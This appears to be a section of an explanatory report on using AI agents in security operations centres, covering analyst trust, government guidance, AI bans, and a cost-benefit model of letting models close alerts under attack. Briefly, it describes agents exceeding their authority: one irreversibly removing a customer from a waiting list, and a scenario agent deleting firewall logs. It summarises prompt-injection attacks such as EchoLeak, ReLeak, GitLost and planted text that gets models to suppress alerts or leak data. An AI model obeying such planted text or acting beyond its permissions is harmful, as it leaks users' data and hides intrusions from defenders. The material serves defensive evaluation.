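Banstola and colleagues think these observations ease the worry about analysts trusting AI too much. Analysts did question the companion when it raised an alarm, but the published counts imply that they accepted all 38 of its "harmless" verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been right, since most alerts are harmless. But nobody checked them independently, and the analysts in Microsoft's trial went wrong on this kind of verdict. If the companion and the analyst both wrongly dismissed an attack, it would appear in these data as agreement.

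Analysts came to use the companion because they could check its work. For the first four weeks they hardly used it, and they would not rely on its written account of what a tool had found, even when the account was correct. The researchers then made the software attach a screenshot of each source page. The companion's model produces only text and cannot invent a picture, so analysts could trust the screenshot without repeating the search. By the last four weeks they were using the companion on almost half of all alerts. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research consistent with this, in which explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the answer is easy. A screenshot shows only what one page contained, so analysts still have to notice if the companion looked in the wrong place.

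The three most frequent users estimated that they saved between 30% and 50% of their time. The researchers could not measure this because the SOC had no record of how long the same work took by hand. Two of the three closed alerts in a median of 7.6 and 9.9 minutes, both below their own estimates for manual work, though one only slightly. The third took 20.6 minutes, within that analyst's estimate for complex alerts but well above the eight minutes given for routine ones. These times include interruptions, so the actual working time was shorter. The analysts also chose which alerts to give the companion, and may have picked those it handled well.

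Analysts may become less cautious as a tool becomes familiar. Near the end of the study, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The companion was an experiment that the university's managers had not formally approved, and analysts knew they would answer for any mistake. Banstola and colleagues expect that this made the analysts more careful, and want to see what happens when a SOC officially adopts such a tool.

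## Government advice on AI agents, and organisations that switched AI features off

The analysts in the university study came to rely on a tool that their managers had not formally approved. During the study, six government security agencies published joint advice for managers who have to decide whether to approve such tools. The agencies were the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and NSA in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA (2026) announced the document on 30 April and CISA (2026) the next day.

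### What the joint guidance recommends

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists prompt injection as a weakness that AI agents inherit from language models, and gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. It then describes five risks that come from giving a model tools and autonomy, and illustrates each with an invented scenario.

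| Risk | What can go wrong | Scenario in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and can then change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The software checks permissions once, at start-up, or doesn't separate agents from one another | A customer-support agent keeps using old permissions after an attacker compromises one of its components |
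| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or someone manipulates it | A patching agent deletes firewall logs because an insider adds that to a routine request |
| Structure | A fault in one agent or tool spreads to the others | Agents accept one another's invented results and pick a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which decision caused an error | Several agents share a payment decision and leave fragmentary logs |

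An appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before it introduces an agent. Most of the items are ordinary security measures, such as strong authentication, minimum access for each role, an isolated environment and a tested incident response plan. The agencies also want credentials to expire when a job ends and owners to use only components they fully understand. Cline failed on at least two of these points, because its bug-report agent could run any command and a long-lived publishing credential remained after the clean-up.

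After that, organisations should start with small, clearly defined tasks and extend an agent's access in stages. They should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never grant them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. A person should approve any high-impact action before the agent takes it, and the people who design or run the system should decide which actions need approval. Someone should also review any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

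Much of what vendors sell to SOCs is hard to fit within that limit, because security logs and reported emails are often sensitive and the systems a SOC protects may be critical. The agencies leave the classification to each organisation, which should rate an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. An analyst can reopen a phishing report that an agent wrongly closed, but only if someone notices the mistake, and nobody looks at suppressed reports. A SOC that rates closures as reversible should therefore be able to say who would find a wrong one.

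The guidance only briefly mentions the option of not adopting an agent. It advises organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive work that may carry less risk, including cutting back or dropping low-value processes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was more direct when it promoted the document. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the centre asked organisations to consider whether they really needed AI for a given use. The centre called an agent "not ready for deployment" if its owner cannot understand, monitor or contain it.

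None of the agencies opposes AI in security work. In separate advice for security chiefs, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote that AI can significantly enhance cyber security. Cline's bot had all three of the design flaws that the directorate said open new routes for attackers: too much access, reliance on untrusted inputs, and automated actions without safeguards.

The joint guidance describes scenarios but includes no measurements, so it cannot show how much each recommendation reduces risk. The agencies concede that current tests make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Some of the recommended measures also depend on safeguards that have performed poorly in experiments. For example, the guidance recommends human approval at many points, but analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial often accepted the agent's wrong "harmless" verdicts. Limits on access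 do not depend on a person catching the agent's mistakes, and the agencies close by advising that containment and reversibility come before efficiency.

In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a real case in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user what they had asked for, and then could not undo it. No attacker was involved. On 20 August Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued interim advice after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. It again recommended isolation, human oversight and tightly controlled access, and said formal guidance was still to come, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

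### The US House of Representatives bans Copilot, then buys it

In March 2024 the chief administrative officer of the US House of Representatives, Catherine Szpindor, declared Microsoft Copilot "unauthorized for House use" and said it would be removed from and blocked on all House Windows devices. Axios' *Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot* (2024) quotes the reason given as "the threat of leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services". Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Copilot Use Banned in House Amid AI Data Concerns* (2024) independently confirmed the email announcing the ban. The ban covered the commercial version, and Szpindor's office promised to evaluate the government version that Microsoft was preparing. In June 2023 the House had banned the free version of ChatGPT but allowed limited use of the paid one.

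The ban probably had little effect on staff at the time. FedScoop found in 2024 that some congressional offices were trying out generative AI, but few had adopted it.

The House reversed its decision about 18 months later. On 17 September 2025 Speaker Mike Johnson announced up to 6,000 licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, with "heightened legal and data protections" according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). FedScoop's *House staffers will have access to Microsoft Copilot this fall* (2025) describes a one-year pilot that followed more than two years of testing and reviews. A hearing record from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) shows that 150 members' offices had licences before every office became eligible in January. In July 2026 the Committee on House Administration invited staff to build their own AI tools in a secure test environment, according to its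 *Subcommittee on Modernization & Innovation Announces Launch of House AI Innovators Pipeline* (2026).

The 2024 ban concerned data that ordinary use would send to an outside company. Contract terms and an approved supplier can deal with that risk, but they don't prevent prompt injection, which neither Axios nor FedScoop mentions in reporting the reversal. Exposure to injection may even have grown. A stand-alone chatbot processes only what someone types or pastes into it, but staff can connect the version the House bought to their files and email, and congressional offices get a lot of mail from strangers.

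Three months before Johnson's announcement, Aim Labs had published EchoLeak, an attack that began with such an email. Microsoft had fixed that flaw, but SearchLeak and ReLeak came to light while the House was using the product. If the House's version had the ReLeak flaws, an attacker outside the House could have used one email to take data from a staff member's files until Microsoft completed its repairs in November 2026.

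### The European Parliament and built-in AI features

In February 2026 the European Parliament disabled AI features built into the devices it issues to members and staff, according to Politico's *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears*, which is based mainly on an internal email. In the email, the technical support desk wrote that some features sent data off the device for tasks the device could do itself. The desk was still working out how much data reached the companies providing the features, and considered it "safer to keep such features disabled" until it knew.

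The Parliament declined to tell Politico which features it had disabled. The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026) mentions writing assistants, and Digital Watch's *AI features disabled on MEP tablets amid European Parliament security concerns* adds virtual assistants. Digital Watch mentions only tablets, while Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* also includes laptops and calls the measure temporary.

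The Parliament's decision was also about data leaving the organisation, but it was not based on a finding like the House's. The Parliament did not know what its devices were sending, so it switched the features off until it did. That is a sensible default for features that a software update adds without anyone having chosen them.

Digital Watch reports that the Parliament's decision did not apply to most third-party apps, so the protection was partial. A member who could no longer use the built-in summaries could still paste the same document into a chatbot app and send out the same data. The Parliament also advised members to review the AI settings on their own devices, but it could not require them to.

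### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

Gartner, which sells research and advice to businesses, recommended in December 2025 that its clients block AI browsers, which have a built-in assistant that can summarise pages and carry out transactions on websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists risks including indirect prompt injection, mistaken actions, expensive wrong purchases, and passwords lost to phishing sites. Gartner also expected employees to tell the browser to complete their security training for them.

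Of the three refusals, only Gartner's cited prompt injection. It was also advice, which Gartner's clients may not have followed. Those who did lost only some convenience, since an ordinary browser still opens every website.

Gartner's advice to block AI browsers was meant to be temporary. Its report's title includes the words "for Now", although Thurrott's *Gartner: All AI Browsers Should be Blocked for Foreseeable Future* quotes a longer period from the text. One of the reasons for the advice has since weakened, because Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in Anthropic's own browser test. That test did not cover the risks of browsers making wrong purchases or employees using them to skip training. A company that blocked these browsers in 2025 has reason to test them again.

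| Decision | Risk cited | What people lost | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House bans Copilot, March 2024 | Data reaching unapproved cloud services | A tool few offices had adopted | Reversed in September 2025 |
| European Parliament disables built-in features, February 2026 | Unknown amounts of data leaving devices | Writing and virtual assistants | Described as temporary |
| Gartner advises blocking AI browsers, December 2025 | Injection, mistaken actions, stolen passwords | Convenience | Not known how many clients complied |

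### Whether staff turn to unapproved tools

A common objection to bans is that staff will use the tools anyway, on personal accounts that nobody monitors. The best evidence from these cases is a Washington Post investigation based on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted it as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* in August 2026, almost a year after the House ended its ban.

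One Republican aide had loaded all his phone contacts and years of text messages into a personal Claude account to build a database of reporters. A former senior staff member described his office's use of ChatGPT and Claude as a "free-for-all". A press secretary caught her assistant breaking the office's policy. Most of those interviewed said they did not know the rules, and nobody could name anyone the House or Senate had disciplined.

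All this happened while the House allowed staff to use Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for official work. Only about half of the 6,000 Copilot licences were in use. Some people may have gone elsewhere because, according to the Post, Copilot is set up to refuse requests to criticise politicians or parties, which is a large part of a congressional press office's work. Wilson (2026), who trains congressional staff to use AI, gave the House another explanation in March, saying that staff were unsure what the rules permitted and that security reviews took too long for a technology that changes so fast.

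Nobody measured House staff's use of unapproved tools before and after the ban, so it is unclear whether the ban drove them to those tools. Lifting it did not end unapproved use. Clear rules, quick reviews and a tool that does the job probably matter more than whether an organisation bans AI tools.

Rules about what staff type also don't cover everything an assistant reads. House guidance forbids staff from putting constituents' information into a chatbot, but a Copilot connected to an office mailbox can retrieve a constituent's email by itself.

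SOCs have a similar problem. A survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, found that 79% of SOCs used AI tools but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow, according to Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026). Elastic, which sells security software, identifies analysts who use AI on their own as the main source of risk. The SANS Institute's own *SANS SOC Survey* (2026) says AI is arriving faster, and with less preparation, than earlier SOC technologies did.

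An analyst who pastes a log into a personal chatbot sends company data to a third party and may get back a summary that an attacker has influenced. But the chatbot usually can't close the company's alerts or run commands on its servers. An approved agent with broad permissions could do more damage, so replacing the chatbot with an agent improves security only if the organisation also limits what the agent can do.

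### The SANS paper on SOCs that refuse AI

Some security specialists argue that refusing AI is dangerous. The SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) asks whether security operations centres (SOCs) that decline AI can keep up with rising alert volumes and faster attackers. Its author, Mathias Fuchs, teaches for the institute and leads investigations at a Swiss security firm. The paper recommends that AI investigate and analysts decide, and it uses a product from its sponsor, TandemTrace, as an example.

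The paper's central argument is that an organisation receiving 4,500 alerts a day and spending ten minutes on each needs 750 hours of work a day, or nearly 94 analysts on eight-hour shifts without breaks. It also cites SANS's 2025 survey, which found that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace and nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated.

The arithmetic is right, and the uninvestigated alerts are the strongest part of the case. If nobody would otherwise read an alert, a model that sometimes dismisses a real attack is still better than no review. Bono made a similar argument about reported phishing emails. But the result depends on the inputs, and the abstract of Fuchs (2026) uses 3,000 alerts a day, which would take about 63 analysts.

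The calculation also assumes that people must either read every alert or hand them to AI. Canale's fusion method can reduce alerts without a language model, although it did much worse on real logs than in the simulation. The calculation shows that a SOC needs to reduce its alerts, but a language model is one of several ways to do that.

Other figures in the paper have a similar problem. It says machine-learning anomaly detection finds previously unknown threats 43% sooner than signature-matching tools, but that technique doesn't require a language model, and an attacker can't manipulate it by hiding instructions in a log line. It also reports that organisations with AI security tools identify and contain breaches about 108 days faster, saving about $1.76 million, but those organisations may also have larger budgets and better staff. The paper cites research in which teams of people and AI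 beat either alone by about 25%, whereas Microsoft's trial found large gains in speed but no increase in the number of malicious emails caught.

Adopters report mixed results. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* (2026) covers a separate SANS survey of 536 IT and security professionals. The share actively using AI in their cybersecurity strategy rose from half to 78% in a year, and 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats. They complained of false positives, failures to catch new threats and confident wrong answers. These are impressions, but they come from people who have used the tools.

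The paper accepts that SOCs run entirely by people may still suit highly regulated organisations and very small ones. Very small organisations may have another reason for caution, because their logs are short and planted text worked best in short logs in the Emerging Evaluations Project's experiment.

### The argument from faster attackers

The other reason to adopt AI is that attackers have adopted it too. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that intruders were combining freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models, which made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. On 1 December the centre warned of a further increase, after two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated network that Britain's AI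 Security Institute had built.

The threat is real, but most of the advice that came with these warnings concerns basic security rather than buying AI. The centre noted that none of the weaknesses in the autumn attacks were new. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the centre's December advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security updates within hours. In June the heads of the agencies in all five countries had asked leaders to put basic controls first, and also described AI as a powerful tool for defence (NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action on AI Preparedness*). An organisation can follow most of this advice without letting a model read anything an attacker has written.

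Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants defenders to use AI. According to Futurescot, in July the centre set out a vision of agents that look for weaknesses in an organisation's systems and others that detect and contain intrusions at machine speed. In an earlier assessment of the threat to 2027, the centre called keeping pace with frontier AI critical to resilience, but also warned that building AI into the country's systems gives adversaries a larger attack surface. By September it was cautioning that defenders "can't use AI in the same way attackers can", in its description of *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026).

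One reason for the difference is that an attacker's agent can fail many times and try again, while a defender's agent that isolates the wrong server interrupts the organisation's own work. Attackers can also use AI to search for wording that fools the defender's model, as Cato's researchers did against Copilot.

A fast response matters most once an intruder is inside. The SANS paper cites a CrowdStrike figure showing that intruders take an average of 48 minutes to move from the first machine to others. Conventional SOCs take hours or days to respond. In Canale's simulation, letting the model isolate accounts and devices sped up containment but stopped only about half as many attacks as having analysts review every alert. A SOC that takes days to respond would gain far more from automatic containment than the simulated analysts did, and fixed rules can trigger it for the clearest signs of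 an intrusion.

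## When leaving the model out is the safer choice

An organisation can usually decide on AI one feature at a time, choosing which kinds of text each feature should read and what the feature may do afterwards. The table compares the main cases on those terms, and its last column applies the on/off test.

| Case | Who writes the text | What the model can reach | What it can do unasked | Harm | Does the attack fail with the feature off? |
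|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, by email (EchoLeak, ReLeak) | Anyone who can email an employee | The employee's mail, files and chats | Retrieve a stranger's email and put images, links or files in its answer | Private data leaves; no known victims | Yes |
| Copilot, by link (SearchLeak) | Anyone whose link an employee clicks | The same | Run a question contained in the link | Private data leaves; no known victims | Yes |
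| Cline's bug-report bot | Anyone with a GitHub account | A build machine and a shared cache | Run any command | Probably led to an unauthorised release | Yes |
| GitLost | Anyone who can open an issue, unless filters hide it | Other repositories that the organisation opened to it | Post a public comment | Private file published, in a test | Yes |
| Agentjacking through Sentry | Anyone with an app's non-secret key | Whatever the developer can reach | Run commands while fixing an error | Credentials exposed, in tests | Yes |
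| GrafanaGhost | An outsider, through logs or a web page | A company's monitoring data | Load outside images | Data leaves, in a test | Yes |
| Email filter with a model | The sender | The message | Release the message | Phishing reaches the inbox | Yes, if the older checks would have blocked it |
| Model that triages logs or alerts | The intruder | The evidence for each alert | Close alerts, in some products | Nobody sees the intrusion | Yes |
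| CodeRabbit | Anyone who can propose a change | Customers' code | Comment on the change | Access to a million repositories | No, a conventional checker let the attacker in |

Only the CodeRabbit breach would have worked without a model. That is not enough to decide whether to switch the other features off, because it does not account for how useful each feature is to its owner.

In the Copilot, Cline, GitHub, Sentry and Grafana cases, a narrower feature would often have prevented the harm. For email filters and alert triage, where the attacker wants only a wrong verdict, the owner has to ask whether the team would catch more attacks with the model than without it.

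### An illustration of the trade-off

Let *c* be the share of the queue that people have time to read. In Microsoft's trial with reported phishing emails, analysts working without an agent caught 79% of the malicious ones. At that rate, a team without an agent catches 0.79 × *c* of all attacks.

Now suppose an agent reads the whole queue and closes whatever it judges harmless. Analysts have time to review everything it leaves open. Let *r* be the agent's recall when nobody tries to mislead it, and *s* the share of attacks that attackers trick it into closing. Analysts in the trial confirmed 88% of the malicious emails that the agent flagged, so the process catches 0.88 × *r* × (1 − *s*) of all malicious emails.

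Bono measured the 0.79 and 0.88. The values of *c*, *r* and *s* that follow are assumptions, and the result illustrates how they interact.

At *r* = 0.95, a team that can read everything catches 79% of attacks by itself. With the agent it catches 84% if nobody misleads the agent, but only 59% if attackers can suppress 30% of attacks. The benefit disappears at about *s* = 0.05, when attackers suppress about one attack in eighteen. A team that can read only half its queue catches 40% by itself, and adding the agent helps until *s* reaches about 0.53.

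The break-even value is *s* = 1 − (0.79 × *c*) / (0.88 × *r*). The next table gives it for four values of *c*, two of which (72% and 37%) come from surveys discussed below.

| Share of the queue people can read | Attacks caught without the agent | Break-even *s* if the agent's recall is 95% | Break-even *s* if it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 79% | 5% | The agent loses even if nobody tries |
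| 72% | 57% | 32% | 19% |
| 50% | 40% | 53% | 44% |
| 37% | 29% | 65% | 58% |

The last column matters because 95% recall is a generous assumption. In Microsoft's own larger samples, its agent's recall was nearer 80%. An agent with that recall cannot beat a team that already reads more than about 89% of its queue, even without an attacker.

The value of *s* depends on how many attackers try and how often they succeed. Canale's adaptive attacker got Gemini 4 to close 17% of the attacks it targeted on the first attempt. At that rate, and with 95% recall, a team that can read everything would be worse off with the agent once about a third of attackers tried. A team that reads half its queue would still be better off with the agent even if every attacker tried. In the log experiment, false claims of authority hid 68% of malicious entries from a small, undefended model. At that rate, the team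 that can read everything would be worse off once about one attacker in twelve tried. These figures come from three different tests (emails, simulated alerts and artificial logs), so at most they indicate the scale of the risk.

### What the calculation leaves out

Sampling error alone could reverse the result for a team that reads everything. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates that an agent that is always right raises recall by 13 percentage points (p = 0.045), with an implied 95% range from almost nothing to about 26 points. If analysts are no better at confirming flagged emails than at judging unsorted ones, their recall is 0.79 instead of 0.88, and the process catches 75% at most.

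The formula also treats each attack as a single alert. But an attack stays hidden only if the agent closes every alert about it, so the true loss may be smaller.

An average value of *s* understates the danger from an attacker who has found wording that misleads the model. The same wording will probably work again in every company that uses the product, whereas different analysts make different mistakes. That attacker's suppression rate is therefore far above the average.

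Finally, the formula counts only missed attacks. It leaves out the hours an agent saves, the speed it adds, and new harms such as data theft through the agent. It doesn't apply to a bug-report bot like Cline's, because the bot was there to save reading time and the owner's risk was a malicious release.

### How many alerts nobody reads

The most important number for a buyer is *c*, and most public figures for it come from companies that sell AI to SOCs. CIO Dive reports on a Ponemon Institute survey for Crogl, which sells an AI platform for security operations. Vectra AI (2026), which sells network detection software, surveyed practitioners around the world, and Techzine gives its figures on unread alerts. Andesite's *SOC teams are unable to investigate 45% of the alerts they receive* promotes a brief based on a 451 Research survey. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) summarises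 a survey for Prophet Security, which sells an AI analyst.

| Sponsor or publisher | People surveyed | Alerts a day | Share not investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crogl | 649 in North America | 4,330 | 63% |
| Vectra AI | 1,450 worldwide | 2,992 | 63% |
| Andesite | Not given | Not given | 45% |
| Prophet Security | 250 | About 100 (median), nearly 1,000 (mean) | 22% (median), 28% (mean) |

All four sponsors benefit if the backlog looks large, yet their estimates differ by a factor of almost three. Across that range, the suppression rate the agent can tolerate in the calculation varies from 26% to 65%, assuming 95% recall.

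Part of the disagreement must come from different meanings of "investigated". According to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026), the average organisation in the Crogl survey has seven people to manage its alerts. If they look at 37% of 4,330 daily alerts, each handles about 229, or one every two minutes of an eight-hour shift. Analysts in Microsoft's trial spent roughly that long on each email, but Prophet's respondents said a thorough investigation takes 75 minutes on average. At that pace, seven people could finish about 45 alerts a day.

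The share of alerts that people read is also a poor substitute for the share of attacks they see, because analysts do not choose alerts at random and even a crude ranking helps. *CT0* (2026) replayed 1.59 million alerts from six computer environments, grouped by machine, rule and five-minute period. A team that ranked the groups only by a count and read a quarter of them would have seen 42.4% of the groups that belonged to attacks. Using 0.25 for *c* would make that team look much weaker than it was and an agent look better than it should.

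Still, some unread alerts are real attacks. In Prophet's survey, 60% of respondents said an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to be material, meaning it put customer data or the business at risk, and 34% said this had happened at least three times in a year. The survey also found that 40% had switched off a detection rule for lack of staff, or said they might. Switching off rules makes a SOC's backlog look smaller than it is, because the missing alerts never enter the queue.

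A SOC can also raise *c* without a language model. In Canale's simulation, a team that opened only the ten highest-ranked case files each day found 25% of attacks when it relied on well-tuned rules and 46% when software had linked people to their devices and services. Better ranking nearly doubled the share of attacks the same team found, but the simulated company kept far better records than most real ones.

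### How often attackers write for a model

Public evidence suggests that planted instructions are rare and mostly clumsy, but that evidence comes from places that are easy to search. Two groups have searched Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages.

Google searched for familiar injection phrases, used its Gemini model to sort the matches, and had people check the results. Many of the planted instructions were pranks. Others tried to make AI assistants recommend a business, or told them to stay away. A small number were unsophisticated attempts to steal data. Some would have deleted a user's files if an assistant had obeyed them, which Google thought unlikely.

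Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%. Google did not publish the number of cases, so the increase could be a few dozen or thousands. The archive also omits most social media. Google expects the scale and sophistication of attacks to grow, because AI systems are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can now automate the work.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) reports 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one page in 124,000. The sites' own operators had placed about 81% of them, often in technical headers that visitors never see. Only 220, or 1.8%, came from users posting comments and similar content, which is the nearest equivalent to a stranger writing into somebody else's bug tracker or log.

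The study also tested whether 13 models would obey such text while summarising a page. Smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. Keeping the page's structure reduced this to between 0.2% and 1.1%, so the risk depends partly on how a developer prepares the page.

Some respectable companies also plant instructions for AI agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the Chinese cloud provider had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for data from the user's computer, as part of its measures against abuse. The company says it will stop. A security team that trusts text from large suppliers would have had no protection against these prompts.

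Neither web study gives a good estimate for a SOC. Both searched for known phrases, mostly direct orders, so they would have missed the plausible excuses that worked best against log and alert models. Most web pages also have harmless authors, whereas a SOC's queue collects text from attackers. The share of attackers who write text aimed at a model could be far higher than one in 124,000, but nobody has measured it. The closest figure is Sublime's count of a few dozen cases of hidden filler in one week's email.

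Recorded incidents are scarce too. Coker reports that prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten if the organisation had ranked risks by incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to block injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be true, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried. OWASP found that misinformation, meaning wrong or misleading output that someone relies on, was among the leading risks by number of incidents. For many buyers today, then, the agent's ordinary mistakes (a low *r*) may do more harm than attackers do (a high *s*).

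This may not last. As more SOCs let models close alerts, attackers have more reason to learn how to mislead them. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that injection is not a technical problem that "you 'solve' and move on". A buyer is choosing for several years, and *s* may change in that time while the agent's permissions stay the same.

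### Options between on and off

OWASP advises designers to assume that injections will eventually get through, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach. None of the AI users in Kohgadai's survey reported full autonomy in their SOC. 44% let the model recommend actions that a person then carries out, 30% let it take low-risk actions by itself, 13% extend that to medium-risk actions, and 13% allow only read-only triage.

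The most common safeguard, used by 57% of these teams, is to have a person review every verdict before the alert closes. The Microsoft figures allow a rough estimate of its value. Analysts still caught 54% of the malicious emails that they saw wrongly labeled "harmless". With 95% recall, reviewing every verdict would raise the share of attacks caught from 59% to 77% when attackers suppress three in ten. For a team that can read everything, the break-even suppression rate would rise from 5% to about 23%.

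But this safeguard requires people to read the whole queue, so a team with a backlog cannot use it. Other teams can, but they save little time.

#### Reordering the queue

A model can also reorder the alert queue without closing any alerts. An attacker who misleads it then gains only a delay, as long as analysts read the whole queue. If they stop partway, an alert at the bottom goes unread, just as if the model had closed it.

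Ranking alerts with a model can push attacks down the list even when no attacker interferes. In the experiment with 1.59 million alerts, *CT0* used a model built for cybersecurity to rank the groups. A team reading the top quarter would have seen 6.0% of the attack groups, compared with 42.4% with the simple count and about 25% in random order. The model received only the name of the rule that had fired and a rough count, so one with access to the full evidence might do much better. This result is a good reason to compare any model's ranking with a very simple one before relying on it.

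#### Giving the model only the unread part

A team with a backlog is safer if people keep reading the alerts they read now and the model searches only the rest. The team then catches 0.79 × *c* as before, plus (1 − *c*) × 0.88 × *r* × (1 − *s*) from alerts nobody would have opened.

| Team that can read half its queue, agent with 95% recall | Nobody misleads the agent | Attackers suppress 30% | Attackers suppress everything |
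|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Agent reads everything first | 84% | 59% | 0% |
| Agent reads only the unread half | 81% | 69% | 40% |

The team gives up about two points in the best case and can never do worse than it did without the agent. This guarantee depends on two conditions. Ordinary rules must decide which alerts go to people, since an attacker could otherwise steer an alert away from them. People also need extra time to read the alerts the model flags, because taking that time from the half they were already reading would break the guarantee. Canale's fixed rules similarly send the highest-risk alerts to analysts before the model sees them.

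The same idea applies to an email filter whose model can hold back messages but not release them. Such a filter may produce more false positives, because the model can no longer release messages that the older checks block by mistake. Tom Gould of the consulting firm West Monroe told IT Brew that "AI shouldn't be the only thing deciding whether something is safe".

#### Read-only access and no way out

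Read-only access prevents an agent from deleting logs, isolating the wrong server or changing code, but it doesn't prevent wrong verdicts or data leaks. An agent can leak data through its answers. In EchoLeak, Copilot mostly read and answered, and the GitLost agent needed only permission to comment.

Removing every outbound channel deals with data theft more directly. SOCs lose less than offices do by removing these channels. For example, Google removed links from its log summaries. ReLeak is a reason to enforce the block in the network, because a product can have outbound channels that neither its vendor nor its customer has listed.

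Some organisations cannot use cloud-hosted AI. TechSpective reports that 45% of the SOC environments in the Crogl survey run on *air-gapped* networks, which have no connection to the internet. These organisations can still run a model on their own machines, which also addresses the worry of 61% of respondents that AI vendors would train on their security data. But models small enough to run locally are often easier to mislead, as in Khodayari and colleagues' test.

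### Conditions that favour leaving it out

A team that already reads nearly all its alerts should be the most reluctant to let a model close them. The team can measure *c* in a few days but can only guess at *s*. Small companies that get a handful of reported phishing emails a day are in this position, as are open-source projects with a few bug reports a week. The more thorough the reading has to be, the fewer teams can read nearly everything. About a quarter of Prophet's respondents receive fewer than 50 alerts a day. Fifty alerts take one person less than two hours at two minutes each, but nearly five people a full day at 45 minutes each.

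The case for leaving out the model is also stronger when attackers can practise, as they could on a copy of Cline's project. A determined intruder can buy many commercial products and practise on them too. An organisation that expects skilled, patient attackers should use a higher *s* than one that mainly receives mass phishing, where most senders will not practise first. Two companies could therefore reasonably make opposite decisions about the same product.

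Some mistakes do so much harm that no amount of saved reading time justifies the risk. A company may recover from wrongly closing a phishing report if other defences stop the attack, but it cannot recall malicious software that thousands of people have installed. A model that reads strangers' text should therefore have no route to publishing credentials, payment systems or controls that can shut down a service. If the feature cannot work without such a route, leaving it out is safer.

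Leaving the model out is also safer when a feature needs private data, outsiders' text and a way to send information out to be useful. An office assistant that searches an employee's mailbox comes close to this by design. Switching it off for everyone would mean giving up a lot to prevent an attack with no known victims. A company could instead keep outside email away from the assistant, or disable it only for the few people whose mail would be most valuable to a thief, such as those negotiating an acquisition.

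Some jobs do not need a language model. Fixed rules can label bug reports, and better ranking can shorten an alert queue, although these methods also make mistakes and attackers can learn to evade them.

For a SOC that leaves most of its alerts unread, refusing the model would be the riskier choice if the agent cannot leak data or change systems and better alert ranking could not close the gap first. On the figures above, even an agent with 80% recall that attackers fool half the time would catch 35% of attacks, while people who can read only 37% of the queue would catch 29%.

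## What buyers and regulators can ask for

A buyer can measure how much of its queue its staff already read. It has to get other facts from the vendor, such as what the product connects the model to and how well the model resists attacks. Buyers can ask for these before signing a contract, and European law is starting to require vendors to provide some of them.

### Six questions for a vendor

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Answer that would not |
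|---|---|---|
| Who can write what the model reads? | A list of every source, marking those that outsiders can write to | "Only your own data" |
| Which data and actions can the model reach? | The permissions and outgoing network routes in this customer's set-up, with a test of each limit | A general description of safeguards |
| Can the customer switch it off completely, and is it on by default? | A demonstration that text stops reaching the model | A setting that hides the button |
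| Which verdicts close an alert that nobody has seen? | The rules for closing, and an independent recheck of closed alerts | Hours saved |
| How does it perform against an attacker who retries? | Success rates after one, ten and 100 attempts on the current version | A single average |
| How quickly does the vendor answer reports of flaws? | Dates of report, reply and repair for past flaws | A statement that security is a priority |

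A vendor's assurance that its model reads "only your own data" does not rule out injection, because that data can include text from strangers. In the EchoLeak attack on Copilot, it included a stranger's email in the employee's mailbox. A buyer can check the vendor's list of what the model reads by submitting a harmless marked phrase through the buyer's own contact form or a failed login, then searching for the phrase in the record of what the model received. If the product keeps no such record, the buyer could not investigate an injection afterwards either.

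Permission lists can also mislead, as Cline's shared cache and Copilot's supposedly offline sandbox showed. Buyers should therefore ask which other systems share storage or credentials with the model, and have someone try to connect to an outside server from inside the product.

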